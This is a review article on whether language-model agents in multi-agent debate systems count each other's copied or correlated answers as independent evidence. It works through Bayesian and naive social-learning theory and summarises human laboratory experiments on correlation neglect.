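# Do language-model agents count each other's answers as independent evidence? Double counting in theory, human experiments and tests of models

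## What it means to count another model's answer as evidence

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task and answers or acts on the result. Developers often give several agents the same question, let them read each other's answers, and take one answer from the group. For each agent, the others' answers are evidence. If one agent answers 31 and a second agent gives the same answer, how much more likely 31 is to be right depends on how the second agent got it. The second answer adds evidence if that agent worked the problem out alone, but adds nothing if it copied the first. A reader who treats a copied answer as a new finding is double counting, which means letting the same information change their belief more than once because it arrives in several reports.

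In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first systems of this kind, mostly with three copies of ChatGPT over two rounds. In one of their questions, each face of a cube has a positive integer, and each corner has the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The eight products add up to 1001, and the agents must find the sum of the numbers on the faces. Working alone, the agents answer 18, 1001 and 31. Each agent then receives the other two answers, with the reasoning behind them, and a prompt to use them "as additional advice". In the second round all three answer 31, which is correct because 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13 and the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13.

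Three agents voted for 31, but only one found the number on its own. How much evidence the other two votes add depends on how those agents reached them, which the final tally doesn't show. If they checked the first agent's reasoning step by step, their agreement adds some evidence, because a check might have exposed a mistake. If they merely went along, the three votes are no more evidence than one.

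### How agents come to share answers

The simplest arrangement is independent voting, in which the agents never see each other's work and the most common answer wins. In a debate, agents read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They then vote, talk until they agree, or leave the decision to a judge that reads the transcript. In a chain, each agent reads the previous agent's output and passes its own to the next, so an early error can spread to later agents. In other systems, a model merges the agents' reports into a final answer. *VeriMoA* (2025) describes the best-known design of this kind, Mixture-of-Agents, as layers of "proposers" whose complete answers go to an aggregator, the model or formula that turns several reports into one answer. The proposers may be different models or repeated runs of the same model.

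*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) classified 151 debate set-ups from papers published between 2023 and 2025. In 72.2% of them, every agent could read every other agent's messages, and 86.1% passed messages on word for word. In 81.5%, all agents ran on the same underlying model. Of the 97 set-ups with a formal rule for deciding the outcome, 46.4% used a majority vote. In the typical debate in this literature, therefore, copies of one model read everything the other copies wrote, and then each copy votes.

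Prompts in these systems are more likely to include a warning about error than about repetition. The merging prompt that *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) adapts from Mixture-of-Agents includes a warning that some of the responses "may be biased or incorrect", but nothing about whether several might come from one source. Both matter for merging. If five answers each have a one-in-three chance of being wrong, their agreement is stronger evidence when their errors are independent than when they tend to be wrong together.

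### The Bayesian benchmark

To judge whether an agent gives another agent's answer too much or too little weight, we need to know the correct weight, which models of Bayesian social learning provide. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets up such a model for language-model agents. The model includes a hidden state, a fact that no agent observes directly. In one example, this is whether a social-media user spreads hate speech. Each agent in turn reads some of the user's posts and extracts a private signal, a verdict that is right 80% of the time. This signal is private evidence, meaning information the agent has obtained itself. The agent also sees earlier agents' decisions, but not the posts they read. What it learns from those decisions is social information. The agent combines its private evidence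 with this social information and announces its own decision.

Under Bayes' rule, a new signal multiplies the odds for a claim (the probability for it divided by the probability against it) by the likelihood ratio, which is the signal's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each independent piece of evidence adds its own amount to the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%.

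Suppose a source is right 65% of the time, the reliability used in the tests in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026). A "yes" from that source adds ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, to the log-odds that the claim is true. Starting from a probability of 50%, one such report justifies 65%. Three independent sources that all say "yes" add 1.86, which gives a probability of 86.5%. Now suppose one source says "yes" and two agents repeat it word for word. Once the original is known, the copies would be the same whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds zero. The three reports together still justify only 65%.

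Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Shao and colleagues model them with a source that may be wrong and several reports that each repeat its value, with occasional copying errors. They adjust the source's accuracy and the rate of copying errors together, so that each report has a 65% chance of being right and only the correlation between the reports' correctness varies. The table shows results for three agreeing reports from one source.

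| Correlation between reports | Second report adds | Third report adds | Worth in independent reports | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

The fourth column gives the effective number of independent reports, which is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the source is right about 75% of the time and each report garbles it about one time in five. The second report is still worth half of a new independent one because garbling is unlikely when the reports agree. But the source may be wrong however many reports agree, so the probability that their shared answer is right can't rise above 75%. It is therefore an error here to count every report in full or to count the source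 only once.

### Equal weight, and no second helping

Bayesian learning requires an agent to give equally good information equal weight, no matter who found it. A 65% signal adds 0.62 to the sum for the agent that drew it and for any agent that hears a faithful report of it. An agent that gives the signal less weight because someone else found it is discounting others. Bayesian learning also requires an agent to count each piece of information only once, however many times it turns up. An agent can meet either requirement and still fail the other.

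An agent can mistake repeated information for independent evidence and also give second-hand information too little weight, and the two errors can cancel out. Suppose an agent has a 65% reliable signal of its own and reads two other agents, both of which repeat the same outside report, also 65% reliable. There are only two pieces of information, so the correct log-odds are 1.24, a probability of 77.5%. An agent that takes both answers at face value reaches 86.5%. An agent that also treats them as separate findings, but gives second-hand information half weight, adds 0.62, 0.31 and 0.31 and reaches the correct 77.5%. If the two other agents had independent signals, the same method would still produce 77.5%, but the correct figure would be 86.5%. An experimenter who looked only at final confidence in the first situation would find nothing wrong. To tell the errors apart, an experiment has to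 vary who holds the information separately from how often it arrives.

A Bayesian agent works out what each answer rests on, and this sometimes leads it to count an answer negatively. It is often misread as an agent that accepts every answer as independent evidence. The naive learner does that, because it assumes that each answer it sees rests only on the speaker's private evidence. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) explicitly introduces this assumption as a mistake, in contrast to rational agents, and the theory of naive learning describes its consequences.

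*Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) shows this with four agents who each draw a private signal and announce their full probability. Agent 1 has only its own signal. Agents 2 and 3 each read agent 1, and agent 4 reads all three. Agent 1's signal therefore reaches agent 4 three times, once directly and once through each of the other two answers. To count each signal once, agent 4 should add the log-odds of agents 2 and 3, subtract those of agent 1, and add those of its own signal. If all four are 65% signals for "yes", agent 4 ends at 92%. A naive learner in its place would add all three answers to its own signal, counting six signals instead of four, and end at 98%.

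Even a rational agent cannot always remove the double counting completely. Suppose agent 4 cannot see agent 1's answer and so cannot subtract it. In Dasaratha and He's model, where signals follow a bell curve, agent 4 does best by giving the answers of agents 2 and 3 a weight of two thirds each. This counts agent 1's signal one and a third times, and the signals of agents 2 and 3 two thirds of a time each. Agent 4 is then as accurate as someone with 3⅔ independent signals, although four exist. The loss is small with so few agents. But both calculations assume that agent 4 knows who read whom. An agent that receives other agents' answers in its prompt often doesn't know this.

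### Where dependence comes from

Dependence is the degree to which two reports tend to be right or wrong together, given the true state. The most familiar cause is a shared document. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. One has examined its audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but they derived them all from a single credit-rating report. Both groups vote three to nothing. Agents are in the second group's position whenever a system gives them the same file or their searches return the same page.

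Agents also become dependent by reading one another's answers, and an agent can then mistake its own earlier view for independent confirmation. In an example from *Social Learning in a Human Society* (2014), a customer gives a restaurant a poor rating, later sees a poor rating from someone else, and takes it as confirmation. If the other person had read her rating before writing, the second rating partly repeats her own opinion. Jain and Krishnamurthy call this data incest, a term from engineering, and show how it could arise among language-model agents that broadcast updated beliefs without tracking whose observations those beliefs already include.

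Shared training is harder to see. Agents that run on the same base model learned from the same text, so they may misread a question in the same way even if they are given different documents and never communicate. Keeping agents apart until they vote stops them from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove the errors they share from training. Measurements of how often models err together, including models from different developers, show how serious this problem is.

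Double counting usually comes from correlation neglect, which means treating reports that share a source or an error as if they were independent. Careful reading cannot always prevent it, as Bara proves with two reports that both say "yes", each right 70% of the time. If one is a copy, the correct probability is 70%, and if they are independent it is 84.5%. The text can be identical in the two cases, so an aggregator given only the text must produce the same number for both and will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. Reports with different wording may still share a source, and two sound investigations may well produce the same sentence. The aggregator lacks provenance, the record of where a report's information came from. Even that record has gaps. Bara points out that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct it using what it learned in training, so its paraphrase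 is then more than a copy.

### Measuring the damage

Double counting often changes a group's confidence but not its answer, as when three agents repeat the same "yes". It changes the answer when the copies together outweigh a stronger independent report. For instance, two agents might repeat one 65% report for "yes" while a third gives an independent 70% report for "no". Counting the repeated report once gives 56% for "no", but counting it twice gives 60% for "yes". Accuracy scores can reveal a wrong answer but not a change in confidence alone, so studies also measure stated confidence.

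Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a group reports 86.5% confidence on each of 200 questions, it should be right on about 173. But if each report rested on three copies of one answer from a source that is right 65% of the time, the group would be right on about 130. An agent can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless, if it answers 50% to every question in an evenly balanced yes-or-no quiz.

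The Brier score, which also covers this case, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over questions. Lower is better. With three copies of a 65% source, stating 65% gives an average score of 0.228, while double counting the copies and stating 86.5% gives 0.274. Always stating 50% would give 0.25, so the double counter does worse than an agent that ignores the evidence. Shao and colleagues split the expected score into a part that no one can avoid, because the evidence is weak, and a part equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the exact posterior, which is the correct probability given everything the agent was shown. For the double counter, these parts are 0.228 and 0.046. Researchers can isolate the second part only when they built the problem themselves and can compute the exact posterior.

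When answers give a quantity as an interval, coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. It should be about 95% for 95% intervals. Bara had a small language model read memos about the revenue of 300 fictional companies and combined its estimates with a formula that assumed they were independent. Coverage fell from 94.0% with one estimate per company to 26.3% with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the formula narrowed the interval with each estimate even though all 32 shared any error in the memo.

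## What theory predicts when answers are counted more than once

When an agent double counts a source, its answer gives that source too much weight, and whoever reads the answer may count the source again. Since the 1970s, statisticians and economists have modelled how this error builds up, mostly to describe people. In some of their models, agents average the opinions they hear, which can give some agents too much influence but never makes anyone more confident than the most confident agent was at the start. In others, agents add the opinions together as separate pieces of evidence, which can make them nearly certain even when the evidence is weak.

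### Averaging, round after round

The best-known averaging model goes back to a 1974 paper by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Every agent starts with an opinion, such as a probability or an estimate of a price. In each round, it replaces its opinion with a weighted average of other agents' opinions from the previous round, and may include its own. Each agent's weights add up to one and never change. If *p*(*t*) is the list of opinions after round *t* and *T* is the table of weights, then *p*(*t*) = *T p*(*t* − 1).

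The agents eventually agree if every agent can hear every other, directly or through others, and their opinions don't cycle. (Two agents who each adopt the other's opinion will swap opinions forever.) The opinion they settle on is a weighted average of their initial opinions, and an agent's weight in that average is called its influence.

Suppose A talks with B, B talks with C, and in each round every agent takes a simple average of its own view and its neighbours' views. The agents eventually agree on a weighted average of their starting views, with weights of 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. B's starting view gets 1.5 times the weight of A's or C's, even though B knows no more than they do, because A and C both absorb it and then repeat it back to B.

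DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term "persuasion bias" for the failure to allow for repetition in the opinions one hears. In their model, agents update their estimates over several rounds by averaging the ones they hear. Under Bayes' rule, each agent should do this in the first round if the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, giving more weight to the more precise ones. From the second round on, the opinions an agent hears already reflect one another, so it should count only what is new in them. Instead it keeps using the first-round weights. As a result, an agent's influence depends on how well connected it is as well as on how accurate it is.

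The damage may still be small. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when a very large group of such agents would settle on the truth, assuming that every agent starts with an independent estimate that is right on average. They found that the group does so if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero as the group grows. Otherwise, one agent's error keeps a fixed share of the final opinion, however large the group.

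A coordinator is enough to break this condition. Suppose the coordinator averages its own view with those of 999 specialists, and each specialist averages its own view with the coordinator's. Because listening goes both ways and each agent weights the opinions it averages equally, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of opinions it averages. The coordinator therefore has a third of the influence. If the 1,000 starting estimates were equally precise, the final opinion is only about as accurate as a plain average of nine of them.

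The same can happen with a small group that everyone listens to. Golub and Jackson explain why such a group can't be relied on to correct itself. Suppose the truth is 0, the group's members start at 1 and everyone else starts at 0. If each outsider gives the group's answers at least a tenth of the weight, every outsider is at 0.1 or higher after one round. Only the group could bring them back to 0, and a group with that much influence could also have moved them away from the truth.

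These results describe the limit of very large groups. For a fixed number of agents, averaging makes the best use of their information only if the weights meet an exact condition derived by DeMarzo and colleagues. Real networks would rarely meet it. The model also assumes that every agent starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops that assumption and finds that networks that would otherwise reach the truth may keep only a fraction of the available information. In the worst case, the final opinion reflects only what a single agent knew. A system in which one or two agents search for documents and the rest only discuss them is closer to this version of the model.

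### Adding and averaging

Suppose three agents each assign a claim a 65% probability and all read each other's answers. If they treat the three opinions as independent evidence, they add the log-odds. The table compares this with averaging, assuming nobody receives new information after the start.

| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding log-odds | 86.5% | 99.6% | over 99.9999% |
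| Averaging log-odds | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Correct, if the three sources were independent | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Correct, if all three had one source | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Adding up the evidence from each source is correct if the sources are independent, but counting the same evidence again is wrong whether or not they are. Averaging keeps repeated answers from raising confidence, but it also gives no extra confidence when independent sources agree.

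The difference between averaging and adding comes from what the weights add up to. In DeGroot's model they add up to one, while an agent that adds three opinions gives each a full weight of one. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) identifies this as the source of the redundancy in models where agents add. Working in log-odds has little to do with the difference. Gilardoni and Clayton (1993) showed that experts who average repeatedly on that scale reach consensus under essentially the same conditions as when they average plain probabilities.

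The correct weight usually lies between the two, and a formula from research on expert forecasts shows where. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a decision maker who receives several estimates with correlated errors. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate their result for the simplest case. If *k* estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has the same correlation *ρ*, the effective number of independent reports is

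*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*].

If each error has variance *σ*², the average of *k* independent estimates has variance *σ*²/*k*. If each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, their covariances multiply that variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. The average then has the same variance as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates.

At a correlation of 0.3, three reports are worth 1.9 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7, and no number of reports is worth more than 3.3. The ceiling is always 1/*ρ*, so at 0.6 it is below 1.7. (The slightly lower figures given earlier for correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 apply to three yes-or-no reports that happen to agree. This formula is for numerical estimates with bell-curve errors.)

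For evidence of this kind, the correct weight on the log-odds of each of *k* reports is 1/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*], where *ρ* is the correlation between reports. The weight is 1 when the reports are uncorrelated, which means adding their log-odds, and 1/*k* when they are perfectly correlated, which means averaging them. For example, if five reports each justify a probability of 65% alone and have a correlation of 0.5, the correct combined probability is 73.7%, compared with 95.7% from adding and 65% from averaging.

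Experts' judgments can be highly correlated even if the experts never talk to one another. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's page sales from the same five facts. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies of doctors, economic models and sports forecasters, the figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. If the errors in the *Time* forecasts were also correlated at 0.60, the 13 forecasts would be worth about 1.6 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because accurate forecasts also move together, and the calculation should use only the correlation between errors.

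### Naive learners in a line

Adding up answers does the most harm when agents speak in turn, because everyone who comes later reads the early answers. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) analyzes what happens when the agents are naive learners. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe one such learner, a shopper who sees a popular new product and assumes that every buyer had an independent reason to think it good.

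Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the log-odds that each agent's private signal justifies. Agent 1 announces *s*₁. Agent 2 adds its own signal and announces *s*₁ + *s*₂. Agent 3 treats these answers as two separate findings, adds them to its own signal and announces 2*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃. Agent 4 adds all three answers to its own signal and announces 4*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄. From the second agent on, the first signal has half the total weight.

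Dasaratha and He proved that, in any network, the weight of a signal in a later agent's answer equals the number of routes by which it could have travelled there. If everyone reads everyone before them in a line, agent 1's signal can reach agent 4 by four routes: directly, through agent 2, through agent 3, and through agent 2 and then agent 3. A group of naive learners is sure to reach the truth in the long run only if every agent's share of the routes shrinks towards zero. In this line, agent 1's share stays at one half, so the group isn't sure to reach the truth.

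Dasaratha and He also derived the exact probability that such a group becomes certain of the wrong answer. If each agent's signal follows a bell curve and alone would point to the right answer 65% of the time, that probability is 25% for a long line of naive learners. Rational agents would be wrong 11% of the time after ten signals and less than 1% of the time after 40.

Eyster and Rabin showed that watching others can therefore leave a naive learner worse off on average. With the 65% signals, a late agent in the line is right 75% of the time, compared with 65% alone, but it is always certain. Its Brier score is 0.25, no better than that of an agent that always answers 50%. If it had ignored the others and reported the confidence its own signal justified, it would have scored about 0.22.

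The same naive assumption does no harm when agents answer in sequence and each reads only the answer just before its own. That answer includes each earlier signal once, so adding a new signal to it gives the correct result. Eyster and Rabin point this out in a later paper. The harm therefore depends on who reads whom as much as on how the agents reason.

### When a rational agent should subtract

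Eyster and Rabin's *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (2014) describes what agents should do instead of double counting. If agents answer in a line and each one reads all the earlier answers, an agent can simply follow the most recent answer and ignore the rest. In most other networks, a rational agent has to subtract some of the answers it sees, which Eyster and Rabin call anti-imitation. The agent becomes less confident in a claim when one of the others is more confident in it, if all the other answers stay the same.

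In the group of four described earlier, where the fourth agent subtracts the first one's answer, the correct conclusion can be lower than every answer the fourth agent read. Suppose the first agent reports 83%, or odds of 5 to 1, and the two who read it each report 67%, or 2 to 1. Both saw strong support for the claim but ended up less sure than the first agent, so each must have private evidence against it. If the fourth agent has no evidence of its own, it should multiply the two later odds and divide by the first, which gives 4 to 5, or 44%.

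Agreement alone can have the same effect. Suppose three agents answer at once, then three new agents read those answers and reply, and all six report 60%. With no new evidence, the agents in the second group would report 77% after reading three independent answers of 60%. Since they report 60%, each must have private evidence that on its own would justify only 31%. An observer who combines the evidence of all six agents should give the claim a 23% probability, which Eyster and Rabin round to 25%. A debate among language-model agents has a similar structure, except that the same agents answer in every round.

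Eyster and Rabin prove that if an agent subtracts nothing, it can rationally follow only one of several agents who share a source. To show how demanding this is, they describe doctors who see which drugs their predecessors prescribed, but not whether the patients recovered. A good drug cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. A doctor who knows that 32 others have tried a drug and kept using it should still give it up if her own first six patients fail to recover, because only the first of the 32 revealed a success and the rest may just have followed. They had in mind mercury, which doctors used against syphilis for about 400 years, probably doing more harm than good.

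Even a perfectly rational agent can't always subtract out a shared source's error. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, describe many news outlets that each combine one shared source's report with their own research. Say the true figure is 100 and the source reports 130. If all the outlets give the source half the weight, the errors in their own research cancel out and their average is 115. A reader then can't separate the truth from the source's error, no matter how many outlets she reads.

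The reader can correct for the shared source if the outlets rely on it to different degrees and she knows how much each group relied on it. Suppose half of the outlets have better research and give the source a third of the weight, while the others give it two thirds. The two groups then average 110 and 120. Doubling the first average and subtracting the second cancels the source's influence and leaves 100. An agent that averaged all the outlets would still get 115.

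### What happens if agents also discount others

Real agents may give other agents' answers less than full weight, as people in laboratory experiments tend to do. This works against double counting, but Eyster and Rabin proved that it generally doesn't solve the problem. A group still has some chance of becoming certain of a falsehood if it meets two conditions. The first is that no agent gives an earlier answer negative weight. The second is that whenever a certain number of recent agents all raise their log-odds by the same amount, the next agent raises its own by at least a fixed proportion more. An agent could give each answer a twentieth of its proper weight and still meet the second condition, because 21 answers together would count for more than one answer at full weight.

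To see how fast the trouble arrives, let each agent in the line add its own signal to *L* times the sum of all earlier agents' log-odds:

*a*ₖ = *s*ₖ + *L*(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₖ₋₁).

*L* = 1 is the naive learner, and *L* = 0.5 is an agent that gives others' answers half weight. The calculation below is new, not a published result, and assumes that signals are normally distributed and equally precise. Its long-run limit agrees with a theorem of Dasaratha and He.

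At *L* = 1, agent 4 gives the four signals weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their weighted sum is as accurate as 2.9 independent signals, a figure found by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights (64/22). At *L* = 0.5, the weights are 1.125, 0.75, 0.5 and 1, and the sum is as accurate as 3.7 independent signals.

Confidence needs a separate correction. When the claim is true, the log-odds from bell-curve signals have a variance of twice their mean. So the correct log-odds, given only the agent's announcement, are the announced log-odds times the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For agent 4 at *L* = 1, this factor is 8/22, so its log-odds should be 36% of what it announces. At *L* = 0.5, the factor is 1.10, so the agent is slightly underconfident.

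| Agent | Effective number, *L* = 1 | Correction factor, *L* = 1 | Effective number, *L* = 0.5 | Correction factor, *L* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.8 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.36 | 3.7 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 4.3 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.09 | 4.7 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.006 | 5.0 | 0.13 |

With half weight, the two errors nearly cancel at the fourth agent. When it reports 75%, the correct figure is 77%, so the agent would seem to handle social information well to an experimenter who stopped there. The tenth agent follows the same rule, but when it reports 95%, the correct figure is 59%.

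The effective number levels off at 1 + 2/*L*, where *L* is the weight agents give to others. This limit is 3 for naive learners (*L* = 1) and 5 for agents that give others half weight. Stronger discounting raises the limit (to 21 at *L* = 0.1) but never removes it, and it makes early agents slower to learn from one another. Discounting therefore offsets double counting in short chains but only delays it in long ones.

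Rescaling the final answer can't undo all of this. Multiplying the tenth agent's log-odds by 0.13 would make its confidence correct on average but leave the answer on the same side of 50%. The early signals outweigh the later ones, so an outsider who sees only the last answer can't recover the information in the later signals.

### Why more reading can make a group worse

Dasaratha and He study how the density of a network affects what a group learns, and they find the same ceiling. In their model, every link from a later agent to an earlier one has the same strength *q*, which plays the same role as *L*. They use this model as an easier-to-analyze substitute for a random network in which an agent reads each predecessor with probability *q*. The chance that the group becomes certain of the wrong answer rises steadily with *q*. With the 65% signals used above, it is 12% at *q* = 0.25, 23%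 at *q* = 0.75 and 25% at *q* = 1, when every agent reads all its predecessors.

Later agents treat earlier answers as independent findings. This is closer to the truth in a sparse network, where the early agents mostly haven't read one another, than in a dense one, where their answers already draw on each other. Agents still need to read some of the others to learn anything from the group. Dense networks don't cause this problem for rational agents. In a setting that Dasaratha and He computed, with each agent reading three quarters of those before it, the 40th rational agent would be right at least 97.5% of the time.

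The two families of models also make different predictions about density. In large networks of agents that average opinions, density has no effect on whether the group reaches the truth, but in the other family it does. Separation between groups matters in a similar way. When Dasaratha and He divided naive learners into two groups, then strengthened the links between the groups and weakened those within them, the learners became more likely to reach the wrong answer, because opinions settled before enough independent signals had come in.

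Whether the two camps end up agreeing also depends on the form of their answers. If agents state probabilities, the camps always reach agreement, because one eventually becomes confident enough to convince the other. If agents answer only yes or no, two camps that read mostly their own members can disagree forever, even though each agent sees more and more opposing answers.

### Predictions that experiments can test

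Rational agents also follow one another, so following alone is not evidence of an error. Eyster and Rabin recommend testing whether agents follow too much, and the theoretical models give three places to look for this.

The most direct test is whether early speakers dominate. In a line where everyone reads everyone before them, the first signal should have half the total weight in later answers if agents are naive, and a third if they give others' answers half weight. Among rational agents, it would count no more than any other signal of the same quality. An experimenter can give misleading evidence to the first agent in some runs and to the fifth in others, then compare how far the tenth agent's answer moves. In a debate where all agents speak at once, the same test applies to the agent that most others read, instead of the first speaker.

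Confidence should also exceed accuracy, by a margin that grows with each round or each new speaker. New evidence can justify rising confidence, so a rise alone doesn't show double counting. A rise that continues after the agents have run out of new information is better evidence, because it is expected if agents add up each other's answers and ruled out if they average them. Short chains are a poor test for this, since an agent that discounts others' answers may seem well calibrated at the fourth position and be badly overconfident by the tenth.

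Finally, late agents should do worse in dense networks than in sparse ones, as Dasaratha and He found in groups of 40 people. A test has to compare late agents with each other, because early agents benefit from reading more and can hide the effect in a whole-group average.

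## Experiments on whether people double count

In most of these experiments, people count shared information more than once, but not as often as a fully naive learner would. How much they double count depends heavily on the task. Some groups barely do it, but one did it so much that its members would have earned more by ignoring each other. The clearest results come from tasks with a known correct answer, because researchers can then measure any extra weight people give a shared source.

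### One source inside several messages

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) used computers in place of other people. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for closer estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group of participants saw these four estimates. Another group saw A's estimate and three messages, each the average of A's estimate and one other computer's. Everyone knew how the messages were produced and had to pass a quiz on this before starting.

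In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the group with overlapping messages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that A's estimate was 12 can work out from 10.5 that B's was 9. The correct answer is the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. A naive learner averages the messages instead and gets 9.88, which gives A's estimate five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the group with independent estimates and 9.1 in the group with overlapping messages.

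The two groups, 188 people in all, differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is fully naive, and the overlap raised the average score by 0.38. Few people scored near the average. Most of those who saw overlapping messages corrected for A either almost completely or hardly at all. In the version with standard pay, the overlap cost participants about €2.70 each, almost half of what they typically earned for accuracy.

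When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the pay for accuracy, participants spent longer on the tasks but were just as naive. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either. Double counting disappeared when there were only two computers, A and B, and one message that averaged their estimates, although that message was itself the correct answer. Enke and Zimmermann then added two more messages, one repeating A's estimate and one mixing three parts of A with one part of B. Participants could still have copied the correct answer from the original message, but their naivety score rose by 0.34.

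Drawing attention to the overlap worked much better. Another 47 people did five tasks with independent estimates and five with overlapping messages, and knew which kind they were getting each time. Seeing both kinds cut the average score on the overlapping tasks from 0.54 to 0.29, close to the 0.24 scored by people who saw only independent estimates and so had nothing to double count. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do had a similar effect. Many participants could therefore do the subtraction but hadn't noticed that they needed to. Experience helped much less than the hint. In a trading version of the task, participants learned the true value after every round but improved little, if at all.

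### When the sources are other people

People are less predictable than a computer that averages two numbers, because they may or may not have corrected for what they read. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, studied this with 168 students at University College London. Each participant received a private number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips. They also saw every earlier participant's answer, but not the private numbers behind them. They had to state the sum of their own number and all the earlier private numbers. This is the same problem as adding up independent evidence in log-odds, but participants don't have to work with probabilities.

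In one version, participants answered one at a time for 24 turns. As in the theory, the correct rule is to add one's own number to the latest answer, while a naive learner adds it to all the earlier answers. About 75% of answers followed the correct rule, which was 14 times as common as the naive rule from the third turn on. Participants earned £18.25 on average, compared with the £16.99 they would have earned by relying only on their own numbers.

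In the other version, four participants answered at once in each of six turns, and the correct rule involved subtraction from the third turn on. Each turn-2 answer should already include all four numbers from turn 1, so a participant in turn 3 should add up the turn-2 answers, subtract three times the sum of the turn-1 answers, and add their own number. About 35% of answers in turn 3 followed this rule exactly. In the last three turns, where the rule is more complicated, only 10% followed it exactly, and 23% matched the naive sum.

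The table shows how much weight the numbers from turn 1 had in later answers.

| Turn | Correct weight | Fully naive weight | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 125 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 625 | 19.6 |

As a group, participants were far from fully naive, but their answers were still much too large. The true total in the last turn was usually between 10 and 70 in size, while the average answer was above 500 in most games. Participants earned £14.93 on average, but would have earned £18.32 if they had ignored everyone else and stated their own number.

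Someone who reasoned correctly could do just as badly. In one game, a participant in the last turn applied the full formula without a mistake and answered −2,046, when the true total was −2. The formula works only if everyone before has used it too, and several people in that game had added up what they saw without subtracting anything. To subtract the right amount, a participant needs to know how the others reasoned as well as what they saw.

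In a long sequence, a small share of naive people may also be enough to make later participants do worse than if they had ignored the others. Eyster and colleagues simulated 48 turns of the one-at-a-time version, with 81% of answers following the correct rule, 11% following the naive rule and 8% using only the participant's own number. The last person earned £8.26 on average, but would have earned £11.87 by ignoring the others.

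### How many people are naive

The experiment in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) was closer to a debate, because participants saw answers from the same neighbours repeatedly. The participants were 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico City, in networks of seven. Each received a private clue to a yes-or-no question and then guessed several times, seeing their neighbours' latest guesses each time. A naive participant adopts the majority answer among their own and their neighbours' latest guesses, a yes-or-no version of DeGroot's averaging. A Bayesian participant works out what new information each guess contains and allows for the possibility that some of the others are naive.

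Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian and the rest were naive. The two samples differ too much to support a single figure for people in general. The estimates also assume only these two types, so a person who corrects for half of the repetition is counted as one or the other. That assumption may be reasonable for tasks like Enke and Zimmermann's, where most people were close to one of the two extremes. It fits less well when four people answer at once. In that version of Eyster and colleagues' experiment, the correct rule, the naive rule and the rule of stating one's own number together explained only 58% of the answers.

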